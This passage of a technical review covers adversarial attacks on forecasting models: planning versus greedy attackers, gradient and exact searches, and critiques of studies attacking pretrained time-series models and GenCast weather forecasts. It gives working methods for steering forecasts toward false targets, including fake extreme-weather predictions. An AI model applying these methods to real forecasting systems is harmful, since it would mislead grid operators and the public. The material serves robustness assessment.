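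| Attacker | First action | Second action | Forecasts | Loss | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 1.500, 1.800 | 0.890 | 0 | 0.890 |
| Greedy | −0.652 | −0.788 | 1.109, 1.131 | 0.029 | 0.105 | 0.1337 |
| Planning | −0.734 | −0.756 | 1.059, 1.126 | 0.019 | 0.111 | 0.1305 |

Looking ahead saves the attacker only 2.4% here.

The same steps work for longer horizons and for AR models of any order, because the future cost is always a quadratic function of the current state. Let the state $z$ contain a 1 and the latest $p$ values, and write the environment as $z_{i+1} = Az_i + B(u_i + \varepsilon_i)$. If the minimum cost from day $i+1$ onward is $z^{\top}Pz + q^{\top}z + r$, the best action on day $i$ is

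$$u_i = -\,\frac{B^{\top}PA\,z_i + \tfrac12\,q^{\top}B}{\lambda + B^{\top}PB}.$$

This is linear in $z_i$, so substituting it back and adding the loss for day $i$'s forecasts gives another quadratic, with new values of $P$, $q$ and $r$. In the example, the cost from day 1 onward is $0.380x_1^2 - 0.055x_1 + 0.064$, and the formula gives −0.734 again. The attacker computes all these functions before the attack begins.

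Noise only adds a constant to the expected cost, so the policy is the same as without noise. The noise still affects the actions through $z_i$. If $x_1$ turned out 0.2 higher than planned, the attacker in the example would lower the second action by 0.078.

The derivation in Chen and Zhu's appendix adds the last term of $r$ instead of subtracting it. The actions don't depend on $r$, so the mistake affects only the predicted cost.

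The method does not allow for a hard limit on the size of each action. With such a limit, the future cost is no longer a single quadratic function, so the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem each day instead.

### When a greedy attack is worse than none

A greedy attacker can end up worse off than if they had done nothing. Suppose the series follows the One Week model, with weights of 0.5 and −0.6, and starts at zero without noise. The attacker wants every next-day forecast to be 1. Raising the latest value to 2 works at first, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. But a day later, that 2 is the second-latest value and lowers the forecast by 1.2, so the latest value has to be 4.4. The day after that, it has to be 7.28. The values keep growing because each one has to offset the effect of the one before.

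With $\lambda = 0.01$, the greedy attacker aims slightly below the target to save effort, but the values still grow without limit. After five forecasts the total cost is 2.9, compared with 5 for doing nothing. After ten it is 45.5, compared with 10. A planning attacker's total cost after ten forecasts would never exceed 10, because it could plan to do nothing.

For a forecaster with weight $a_1$ on the latest value and $a_2$ on the one before, this happens when $|a_2| > |a_1|$, the attacker targets next-day forecasts, and the attacker puts little weight on limiting effort. For a model of order $p$, the assessor can check whether the polynomial $a_1z^{p-1} + a_2z^{p-2} + \dots + a_p$ has a root of absolute value greater than 1.

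This probably explains why the greedy policy did worse than no attack in one of Chen and Zhu's experiments. In that test, on a simulated linear environment, the mean cost was 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 with the regulator and 1,492 with the greedy policy, which is 11 times the cost without an attack. In a test based on US gross national product, the corresponding costs were 6.87, 3.03 and 3.23, all times $10^{-4}$, so the greedy policy achieved 95% of the regulator's reduction.

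An assessor who uses a greedy attack to represent an unsophisticated attacker may therefore see nearly the full damage on one forecaster and a failed attack on another. The failure also gives only weak protection, because an attacker who notices that costs are rising can stop, and in the One Week example the greedy attack still benefits the attacker over the first five forecasts.

### Nonlinear environments

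If the environment's dynamics are nonlinear, the future cost is generally not quadratic, and working backward no longer gives a formula. Chen and Zhu then use *model predictive control*, which repeats three steps every day:

1. Plan the actions for the next few days, assuming that the noise will be zero.
2. Carry out only the first action.
3. Observe the new value and plan again from there.

Replanning corrects for the noise that the plan ignored and partly for errors in the plan itself. To make each plan, the attacker starts with a trial sequence of actions and approximates the dynamics by a linear model around the path those actions produce. The regulator then gives an improved sequence for the linear model. The attacker repeats this until the actions hardly change. The resulting plan is good but not necessarily the best, so the cost it reaches is no longer a bound on what other attackers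 could do.

Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, simulated an attacker who alters a car's camera measurements to make its driver-assistance system show a chosen warning light at a chosen time. The system uses a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of the distance and speed of the car ahead with each new measurement, so a false measurement also affects later estimates. The attack succeeded with 25 time steps (1.25 seconds) of planning before the chosen moment, but failed without planning. It is an attractive attack whose target is any estimate that produces the chosen light, rather than one specific estimate.

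*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) compares an attacker that plans ahead with one that knows the future. The attacker alters training data one point at a time to pull a learning algorithm toward a target model, so the numbers don't carry over to forecasts. In a simulation with 500 points, the attacker's objective, which it tries to minimize, was 3,643 without an attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker, 1,265 for one that planned with model predictive control, and 1,256 for a "clairvoyant" one that knew all the future data. Planning therefore achieved more than 99% of the reduction that clairvoyance did.

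The planner made larger changes than the greedy attacker early on, to move the model quickly, and smaller ones later. On real datasets it matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven cases where it looked 80 steps ahead, but not in the other three, where limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps. Not knowing the future may be a bigger handicap when attacking a forecast, because a forecast may depend on only five or ten data points, while surprises tend to average out over hundreds.

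### When the attacker has to estimate the models

Chen and Zhu also consider a black-box attacker, who knows neither the environment's dynamics nor the forecaster's model but can observe the series and the forecasts. The attacker first waits and collects data, then fits one linear model to the environment and another to the forecaster. The attacker plans with both models as if they were correct, takes the first action, and refits the models every day on the most recent data.

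In Chen and Zhu's test, the attacker's cost was 4.20 with estimated models and 1.43 with full knowledge, so secrecy nearly tripled it. Secrecy seems to protect more here than in the One Week example, where partial knowledge was almost as good as full knowledge. One likely reason is that this attacker must also learn how the environment responds. A linear model's forecasts are exact functions of the data, but the environment's next value includes noise, so estimates of its dynamics from a short record will be imprecise. By waiting, the attacker also gives up any chance to influence the first forecasts.

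### Two recent attacks on neural forecasters

Two papers from 2026 apply some of these constraints to attacks on neural networks. Both use gradient searches, which follow the slope of the loss to find a perturbation. The attacks aim only to make the forecasts less accurate, so neither paper's attack is attractive.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues study when an attacker who can act only some of the time should do so. Their attack, INTARG, targets a neural network that forecasts power consumption one step ahead. A second model gives an interval for each forecast that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attacker alters the input only when the current interval is among the widest of the recent ones, which happens in fewer than 10% of time steps.

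INTARG attacks when the interval is wide, which is when the forecast is already least reliable. The paper describes these as moments when the model is confident, but a wide interval means the model is uncertain, since by the paper's own explanation the intervals widen in volatile periods.

This makes the main result hard to interpret. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report errors up to 2.42 times as large as those of an attack that does not choose when to attack. But they measure INTARG's error only at the steps it attacks, where the forecasts would probably have been worse than average anyway, and they don't report the error at those steps without an attack. Their results suggest that much of the difference comes from this selection. On one dataset, tripling the size of the perturbation doubled the error of the unselective attack, from 0.117 to 0.237, but raised INTARG's by only 17%, from 0.253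 to 0.297. If the perturbation caused most of INTARG's error, that error should have risen more, although the perturbation's effect could also level off as it grows. Comparing attacked and clean forecasts at the same steps would show how much of the error the perturbation causes.

Choosing when to act could still be useful for an attractive attack. The attacker would act when the target is within reach rather than when the interval is wide.

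To obey their rule of a single change per date, Su and colleagues add up the gradients from all the forecasts that use a date and move that date's value in the combined direction, over ten rounds. They tested this method on four neural networks that forecast 96 steps ahead from 96 past values, with each change limited to 10% of the original value. Averaged over the networks, the mean squared error rose by 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best competing methods raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%.

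However, the competing methods were at a disadvantage because they computed a separate attack for each forecast, and Su and colleagues then picked one of the resulting changes at random for each date. The comparison shows that an attacker should take the constraint into account from the start, but it doesn't show that the new method is better than other methods that do so.

Making a single change per date also doesn't make the attack sequential, because the method chooses each change using every forecast whose inputs include that date, along with the true outcomes. With these settings, some of that data can come from up to 191 steps later. This attacker knows more than the one Alfeld and colleagues assumed, who sees all the inputs but not what happens afterward. An attractive version would need less information, because the distance to a target does not depend on the true outcome.

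For a linear predictor, the attractive version is easy to compute. Let $p$ list one change for each date. Each forecast then shifts by $M$ times the part of $p$ that falls within its inputs. Stacked together, these shifts equal one tall matrix times $p$. This matrix replaces $M$, and the problem is still a quadratic program.

The One Week forecaster shows how much the constraint can matter. Suppose the attacker wants to raise both Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday and Wednesday's forecast for Thursday, and can change each day's value by at most 0.5. Attacked separately, each forecast can rise by 0.55, for a total of 1.10. But raising Tuesday's value raises the first forecast and lowers the second, so with a single false value for Tuesday, the total rise is at most 0.60. An assessor who attacked them separately would overstate the possible shift by more than 80%.

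## Searching for an attack on a nonlinear predictor

Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees are nonlinear, so the effect of a perturbation depends on the inputs, and the attacker's loss is generally not convex. An attacker can still search for a perturbation that lowers the loss, but a much better one may exist when the search stops.

Suppose a grid operator forecasts electricity demand from the temperature $T$. People use more power for heating below 15 degrees and for cooling above 18:

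$$f(T) = 20 + \max(0,\, 15 - T) + 3\max(0,\, T - 18).$$

The true temperature is 14 degrees, which gives a forecast of 21. The attacker wants a forecast of 32 and can change the reported temperature by at most 8 degrees. Lowering the reported temperature slightly from 14 degrees raises the forecast, so a search that follows the slope ends at 6 degrees, with a forecast of 29 and a squared loss of 9. No small permitted change from there reduces the loss, but reporting 22 degrees gives a forecast of 32.

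This could not happen with a linear predictor, because the loss would be convex. Here the two attacks have losses of 9 and 0, but the unaltered temperature, halfway between them, has a loss of 121.

Starting the search at a random permitted temperature helps it find the best attack. The search finds this attack if it starts above 18 degrees, which has a probability of 25%. If it starts below 15 degrees, it ends at 6 degrees, and if it starts in between, it does not move because the forecast is flat there. Five random starts therefore all miss the best attack 24% of the time, and ten all miss it 6% of the time.

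### Projected gradient descent

The standard search under a cap is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). In each round, the attacker moves $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then replaces the result with the nearest permitted perturbation:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_A\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla L(\delta)\big), \qquad \nabla L(\delta) = -2J^{\top}W\,(t - f(x+\delta)).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_A$ is the projection onto the feasible set. $J$ is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, evaluated at $x + \delta$. If the change to each input is capped, the projection reduces any entry of $\delta$ whose size exceeds the cap to the cap. If the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is capped instead, the projection scales down the whole perturbation when it is too long.

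On the One Week forecaster, with the running target, a cap of 0.5 on each day and $\eta = 0.5$, PGD goes from (0, 0) to (−0.5, −0.40) and then to (−0.5, −0.5), the exact optimum. PGD can be slower, even on a linear predictor. As long as no cap binds, each round closes a share $2\eta s^2$ of the gap in a direction with singular value $s$. With $\eta = 0.5$, this share is 84% in the One Week forecaster's most sensitive direction and 25% in the other. In a direction with $s = 0.05$, it would be 0.25%, so 100 rounds would close only 22% of the gap.

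The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) changes every input by the full cap in a single step, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. According to Su and colleagues, the first attacks on neural forecasters adapted FGSM and an iterated version from image research by replacing the classification loss with squared error. FGSM suits an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, but it can overshoot a target. With a cap of 4 on each day in the One Week example, it changes both days by −4 and leaves a loss of 2.70, which is worse for the attacker than the 1.91 without an attack.

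### Minimising size and distance together

The other standard form has no cap. The attacker minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted distance to the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert + c \cdot \text{loss}(f(x+\delta),\, t).$$

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020), Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues credit this approach to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others on image classifiers. Someone attacking a classifier wants the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class. The problem is hard to solve when the chosen class is a strict constraint, so Szegedy and others replaced the constraint with a term in the objective. Carlini and Wagner later built a widely used attack on image classifiers from the same idea. To attack a forecast, the attacker replaces the classification term with the forecast's distance from the target, which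 gives the attractive attack of Alfeld and colleagues with $\lambda = 1/c$.

Alfeld and colleagues, by contrast, square the size of the perturbation in their effort term. Without the square, a small $c$ produces no attack, just as a high flat price per unit deters the paper mill. In the One Week example, the attacker does nothing unless $c$ is above 0.78.

To respect a cap, Dang-Nhu and colleagues run the search with several values of $c$ and choose one that keeps the perturbation within the limit. With a linear predictor, this approach can find the best attack under any cap that binds, because each such cap corresponds to some weight, but with a nonlinear predictor some caps may have no matching weight. In the temperature example, with a squared penalty $\lambda\delta^2$, the best attack lowers the temperature by up to 5.2 degrees while $\lambda$ is above 1.13. Just below that value, the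 best attack instead raises the temperature by 7.1 degrees. Under a cap of 6 degrees, the best attack lowers the temperature by 6, but no $\lambda$ makes that the best penalised attack.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasting networks that return a probability distribution. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next value, draws a value at random from that distribution, feeds it back in and repeats, which produces one random path. The attacker chooses a target value for some statistic, such as expected electricity use 18 hours ahead, and has to estimate both the statistic and its gradient from many of these paths.

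An attacker can estimate the gradient with the *score-function* method or the *reparametrization* method. The score-function method estimates how the inputs change the probability of each path, which tends to give noisy results. The reparametrization method fixes the random draws in advance, so that each path becomes an ordinary function of the inputs and can be differentiated directly. In a test on stock prices, the attacker tried to change the model's output for a stock to "buy" or "sell". With the same limit on the perturbation, reparametrization succeeded in 16% more cases. Testing the forecaster with only the score-function method would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

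In a test on household electricity use, the target was 50% above or below the original forecast. The attack with reparametrization lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test series. It was allowed to change each of the 168 hourly inputs by about 8% if it spread the changes evenly.

### Solving the linear problem repeatedly

The exact methods for linear predictors are still useful, because most predictors are nearly linear over short distances. If the attacker has already found a perturbation $\delta$ and adds a small step $s$, then

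$$f(x+\delta+s) \approx f(x+\delta) + Js.$$

This is a linear attack problem with $J$ in place of $M$ and a remaining gap of $t - f(x+\delta)$. The attacker solves for the step $s$, adds it to $\delta$, recomputes $J$ and repeats.

Suppose a forecaster computes wind power as $0.01v^3$, where $v$ is the wind speed. At a speed of 10 the forecast is 10, and the attacker wants 12.5. The slope there is 3, so under a linear approximation the attacker should raise the speed by $2.5/3 = 0.833$. This gives a forecast of 12.71, which is slightly too high. The slope at the new speed is 3.52, so the next step lowers the speed by 0.061, and the forecast becomes 12.50.

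The linear approximation fails if a step is too long, so the attacker needs a penalty or a cap on $s$. With a very large penalty, the linear solution points in the same direction as the gradient step in PGD, so gradient descent can be seen as repeated linearisation with a heavy penalty on step length. The full linear solution makes faster progress in directions where the predictor responds weakly, but each round takes longer. For a network with 96 outputs, computing $J$ takes 96 backward passes, each taking about as long as running the network once, whereas a PGD step needs one.

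Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) measured how close to linear image classifiers are at the distances that matter for attacks. They moved away from each test image in 100 small steps and tracked the gradient. It changed little from one step to the next. These small changes added up when the steps followed the direction of an attack, but the overall change was small in random directions. An attack that relies on a single linearisation may therefore miss its target, and updating the linearisation along the way should help. DeepFool and FAB, two established attacks on classifiers, do this at every step.

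Melamed and colleagues use the slope only once, to decide which wrong class to aim for. For each candidate class, they divide the gap between the class scores by the rate at which a perturbation can close it. Someone attacking a forecast who would accept any of several targets can choose among them the same way.

### Where exact answers still exist

Many neural networks consist of linear layers and *ReLU* units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. The temperature forecaster has only two units and three pieces, so an assessor can solve one linear problem per piece and keep the best attack. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of units switched on and off, which is too many to check one by one when $n$ is large.

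A *mixed-integer program*, in which some variables can only be whole numbers, handles the combinations more efficiently. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write a unit with input $z$ and output $y$ as

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values that $z$ can take under any permitted perturbation. If $a = 1$, the inequalities force $y = z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$. The solver branches on the values of $a$ and drops any branch that cannot beat an attack it has already found. If it runs out of time, it still returns a lower bound on the attacker's loss, which PGD never does.

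A unit needs no $a$ if its input cannot change sign. With a cap of 0.5 degrees, neither unit in the temperature example can switch, so the forecaster is linear over the feasible set. Solving time therefore depends more on the number of units that can switch than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues needed 46 seconds per image for a network with 48,064 units, of which 312 could switch on average. A network a tenth of that size took 136 seconds because 546 of its units could switch.

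They also compared the exact attack with PGD on classifiers of handwritten digits. On a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate under attack was 4.11% with PGD and 4.38% with the exact method. On a network with the same architecture, trained and tested with changes of up to 0.4, the error rate was 39.22% with PGD and 48.98% with the exact method. PGD missed about a fifth of the errors at the larger limit and 6% at the smaller one. An assessor should be particularly careful with gradient searches when the attacker can make large changes.

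Tree ensembles need a different approach because their output changes in jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. An exact attack on a single tree is easy because each leaf covers a box of inputs. *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (2023) measures the distance to each box to find the smallest change that alters a classification. For an attractive attack under a cap, the assessor would list the boxes within reach and pick the leaf whose value is closest to the target.

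An ensemble adds up the values from many trees, so the attacker has to reach a good combination of leaves. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that even deciding whether any input makes the sum positive is NP-complete. They still solve the problem for ordinary ensembles as a mixed-integer program, with a zero-or-one variable for each test in the trees, such as "is the price below 4?", and a variable for each leaf. The output is a weighted sum of the leaf variables, so the same program works for an attractive attack once the distance to the target replaces the condition on the class. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that such a program can minimise any linear objective, so it can weight changes to some inputs more heavily than others. If the solver finds no solution, no attack exists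 within the limits.

An annual competition of verification tools provides the best current evidence on how much computation exact answers take for neural networks. These tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether any permitted perturbation pushes an output out of a given range. To find how close an attack can bring the outputs to the target, an assessor can ask whether a permitted perturbation brings every output within a distance $r$ of it, and halve the interval for $r$ after each answer. Ten questions narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

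*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven tools answered all 62 questions about networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data. These networks are the closest in the competition to a forecaster. For small vision transformers with two or three layers, one tool answered all 200 questions and the next best answered 123. Image classifiers trained to resist attacks were harder. On 60,000 questions about six of them, the leading tool exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per question on 2,994, or 5%. The organisers drew 60 questions from this set, favouring slow ones, and the best tool answered 63% of them.

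An "exact" answer also depends on the software being correct. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required example. An assessor can check a reported attack by running the predictor on it. A report that no attack exists is much harder to check, so it is worth confirming with a second, independent tool.

### Fre-CW, a test with a linear model in it

*Fre-CW* compares four searches for targeted attacks on two forecasting models, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. The tests use six public datasets of electricity transformer readings, electricity use and weather, with forecasts 96 steps ahead and changes to the normalised inputs capped at 0.25. The first two searches are FGSM and PGD. The third, C&W, adapts Carlini and Wagner's method. It minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert$ plus the mean squared distance to the target, then clips the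 result to the cap. Fre-CW, the paper's own method, adds a loss that uses a Fourier transform to compare the attacked series and forecasts by frequency.

Fre-CW came closest to the target on both models and all six datasets. On ETTh1, one of the transformer datasets, it reduced the mean absolute distance from 0.420 to 0.340 for PatchTST and from 0.403 to 0.316 for DLinear. Here are the mean squared distances for DLinear:

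| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.371 | 0.308 | 0.279 | 0.270 | 0.254 |
| ETTh2 | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| ETTm1 | 0.308 | 0.229 | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| ETTm2 | 0.161 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Weather | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| ECL (electricity use) | 0.159 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Because DLinear is linear, these attacks didn't require a search. Under a cap on each input, the attack with the smallest squared distance to the target is the solution of a quadratic program. PGD would also reach this solution if run for long enough with a suitable step size, and no other method could do better by this measure. But PGD achieved only 59% to 79% of Fre-CW's reduction, so it must have stopped before reaching this solution. On ECL, it did worse than FGSM, which takes a single step. The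 paper gives the number of iterations for C&W and Fre-CW (at most 100) but not for PGD.

It is less clear why C&W did worse than Fre-CW. It may also have stopped early, or its penalty on the size of the perturbation may have worsened its score, which only counts distance to the target. Fre-CW also had a parameter that the experimenters chose from four values. The table therefore doesn't show that frequencies matter for the attack on DLinear. It also doesn't show how close Fre-CW came to the optimum, which the experimenters could have found by solving the quadratic programs.

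Two details of the paper matter for repeating the test. First, the problem statement caps the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but FGSM changes every input by 0.25 and would far exceed such a cap, so the comparison is fair only if the cap applies to each input separately. Second, the printed formula for the frequency loss compares the attacked forecast with the unattacked one, which would pull the attacked forecast away from the target. The algorithm listing correctly uses the target.

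The bigger problem is the target, $y + 0.1|y|$. It depends on the true future series $y$, which no attacker has. The target is also so close to $y$ that most of a forecast's distance from it is ordinary forecasting error. On ETTh1, PatchTST's unattacked forecasts have a mean absolute distance of 0.405 from the truth and 0.420 from the target. An attack that reduces the distance from the target to 0.340 has very likely made the forecasts more accurate.

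The comparison between searches still holds because they all had the same target. But we can learn little from the results about how far a real attacker could pull these models toward a false forecast. Using the honest forecast in place of $y$ would fix this, as Dang-Nhu and colleagues did in their electricity test. However, in one of their stock-trading tests, they too computed the target from the true future returns.

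### Signs of a failed search

A weak result can mean that the predictor is hard to move or that the search was poor. Several signs point to a poor search:

- *Random restarts disagree.* If different starting points lead to clearly different losses, the search is getting stuck, and more restarts may find something better still.
- *A query-only method does better.* Such a method only runs the predictor on trial inputs, so a gradient method, which has more information, should at least match it. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably zero or misleading, as they are for tree ensembles. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, includes a query-only attack that tries 5,000 inputs per image.
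- *A looser cap gives a higher loss.* Every attack permitted under the tighter cap is still available, so the best loss cannot rise.
- *One step beats many*, as on ECL.
- *The loss is still falling* when the search reaches its last round.

A search can show none of these signs and still miss attacks. In the temperature example, all five restarts might end at 6 degrees even if a better attack exists. Melamed and colleagues aimed at different classes and found attacks that AutoAttack had missed, including one aimed at the class that the model ranked 52nd. These misses were rare, affecting at most 0.07% of test images for any model. The 2026 verification competition included problems with hidden attacks that are hard to find with PGD. One tool found 45 of them, while most of the others found fewer than 15.

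For forecasters, a better check is to fit a linear model to the same data, run the search on it with the same cap and number of rounds, and compare the result with the exact optimum. If the search falls well short of that optimum, its results on the neural network are not very reliable either. Coming close is weaker evidence that the search works on the network, because a linear model has no bad local optima where the search could get stuck.

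## What tests on large forecasting models have found

Two studies from 2025 attacked large models that anyone can download and run without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested six general-purpose time-series models. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, by Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, tested GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. Both studies searched for their attacks, so an attacker with the same limits could do at least as well, and possibly better.

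### Six pretrained time-series models

Zhang and colleagues tested six models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. The eight datasets cover electricity, solar power, road traffic, weather, cloud computing, sales and births. Each forecast used the last 128 values of a series. The attacker could alter the most recent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these values, with four caps on the size of each change.

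To compare results, the study defines a score called *relative error deviation* (RED). For a targeted attack it is

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}},$$

where $E$ is the normalised mean absolute distance between the forecast and the target. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A score of 1 means that the attack hit the target, 0 means that it changed nothing, and a negative score means that the forecast ended up further from the target than it started.

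In the One Week example, the forecast from unaltered inputs misses the target (1, 0, 0) by 0.6, 1 and 0.74, a total error of 2.34. If each day's input can change by at most 0.5, the attack that minimizes squared loss reduces the total error to 1.83. RED, the share of the total error removed, is therefore 0.51/2.34, or 0.22. The same attack removes 41% of the squared loss, so scores based on different error measures are not comparable. No attack can reduce the total error below 0.6 for this target, so RED cannot exceed 0.74 and depends partly on how close any attack can get to the target.

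Here are some of the targeted results, averaged over all datasets and caps. Each cell gives the result for PGD first, then for SimBA, a black-box search that tries changes in random directions and keeps those that help. PGD cannot run on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which convert numbers into discrete tokens.

| Model | Forecast flipped | Forecast halved | Drift of 0.1 per step | Last half shifted | Last quarter shifted |
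|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.19 | 0.29 / −0.10 |
| TimeMoE | 0.23 / 0.42 | −0.13 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.46 | −1.54 / −0.19 | −3.76 / −0.90 |
| UniTS | 0.45 / 0.14 | −0.76 / −0.40 | 0.09 / 0.04 | −2.61 / −2.26 | −6.16 / −5.07 |
| Moirai | 0.48 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.12 / −0.25 | 0.01 / −0.36 |
| Chronos | – / 0.06 | – / −0.14 | – / 0.06 | – / −0.49 | – / −0.61 |
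| TabPFN-TS | – / 0.37 | – / 0.69 | – / 0.49 | – / −0.15 | – / −1.07 |

Targets that change the whole forecast were easier to approach than local ones. With every model and both searches, each whole-forecast target scored higher than each local one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth over their context, which makes it hard to move one stretch of the forecast alone. The scoring method probably adds to the difference. A target that shifts only a quarter of the forecast starts with a small total error, so any unintended change to the other three quarters has a large effect on the score.

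### Negative scores and overshoot

A score of −6.16 means the attack left the forecast about seven times as far from the target as before. Doing nothing would have scored 0, so the search failed, and the result is little evidence of how well UniTS would resist a better search.

Part of the problem may be that the search and the score used different measures of distance. For the One Week target that shifts only Friday's forecast, by 0.5, the attack that minimises squared loss reduces that loss from 0.25 to 0.155 but increases the total absolute error from 0.5 to 0.65, giving a RED of −0.30. No attack can reduce the absolute error for that target.

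This cannot explain the worst scores. SimBA only keeps changes that bring the forecast closer to the target. If it measured closeness by squared error, a constant shift of a quarter of the forecast could score −1 at worst, but UniTS scored −5.07. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how a search that rejects harmful changes could end up so far from the target. Until someone does, the local results are weak evidence that local targets cannot be reached.

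Larger budgets at first brought the forecasts closer to their targets, then stopped helping, and sometimes made the forecasts overshoot. This too is a sign of a poor search. One possible cause is PGD's fixed step of 0.05. If the cap on an input is below 0.025 in the same units, each step moves the input to its upper or lower limit, and the search cannot settle on a value in between. An assessor can avoid reporting an overshoot by keeping the best perturbation found during the search, with no perturbation counted as one of the candidates.

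### Which inputs matter most

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each input affected the attacker's objective and counted how often each position was among the 25 most influential. The most recent positions were in this group most often. Moirai was also sensitive to inputs at certain fixed positions, possibly because it processes its input in blocks.

This pattern holds across many forecasts, but a particular target can reverse it. In the One Week example, the running target makes Monday the better day for a small change. A defender who can check only a few values has some reason to start with the latest ones, but an attacker with a known target may prefer others.

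A longer history made the forecasts more accurate but easier to attack. When the attacker could alter half of the inputs, extending the history from 128 to 512 values increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. However, this also let the attacker alter 256 values instead of 64, so the comparison does not show that a longer history is riskier when the number of altered values stays the same.

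### Why TimeMoE's resistance to gradients is weak evidence

SimBA was more effective than PGD against TimeMoE, even though it has less information about the model, so testing with PGD alone would make TimeMoE seem robust. When the target was half the original forecast, PGD moved TimeMoE's forecast slightly away from the target, scoring −0.13. SimBA scored 0.60, about the same as on TimesFM. In the untargeted tests, SimBA also did more damage to TimeMoE's forecasts than PGD did on all eight datasets.

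The likely reason is that TimeMoE is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that switching between subnetworks disrupts the gradient. An attacker can instead use a search that needs no gradient, so this gives a defender little protection.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) found a similar gap on another type of forecaster. Attacks that used no knowledge of the model caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. A weak PGD result may therefore be due to the attack's settings as well as the model's robustness.

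The evidence that UniTS is robust is somewhat better, because SimBA raised its error by at most 23% on any dataset. But PGD more than doubled UniTS's error on the sales data, and two standard searches are not enough to rule out a stronger attack. Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD results, so their scores may partly reflect a weaker search.

### How large were the changes?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even minimal perturbations can steer these models, but this is hard to judge because they cap the size of the perturbations in proportion to each series' variance instead of its standard deviation. With their smallest multiplier, 0.25, the cap is 2.5 standard deviations for a series with a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.025 standard deviations for a series with a standard deviation of 0.1.

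The study's most striking result is that PGD raised TimesFM's error on solar data to about 50 times its normal level. Without knowing the scale of the series, a reader cannot tell whether that took a small change to the inputs. Comparisons between models on the same dataset are more reliable because the caps on input changes are the same. On the solar data, TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable to PGD, even though it was also among the most accurate.

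Defences for these models are still modest. The study of state space models reports that training on attacked inputs reduced the error under attack by up to 10%. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether TimesFM can detect stealthy attacks on physical systems. Such a detector needs testing against an attacker who knows it is there, because PGD misled TimesFM so easily. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) uses several software agents to protect an energy forecaster from falsified meter readings.

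### False extremes in GenCast

A weather model starts from a grid that describes the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasting centres compute this grid by combining observations with a recent short-range forecast, a process called *data assimilation*. GenCast takes two such grids, 12 hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats. It builds each prediction from random noise, so its forecasts vary between runs. Imgrund and colleagues used the median of five runs.

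In one test on GenCast, a hypothetical attacker who controlled one of about 100 weather satellites tried to make the model predict extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead. The targets were 100 places picked from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each with a random date in 2022. The attacker could add noise of up to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the *background error*, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the grid later computed for the same time.

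| Forecast | Noise needed for an extreme, on average | Average increase at 0.25% noise | Detection rate at the noise needed for an extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

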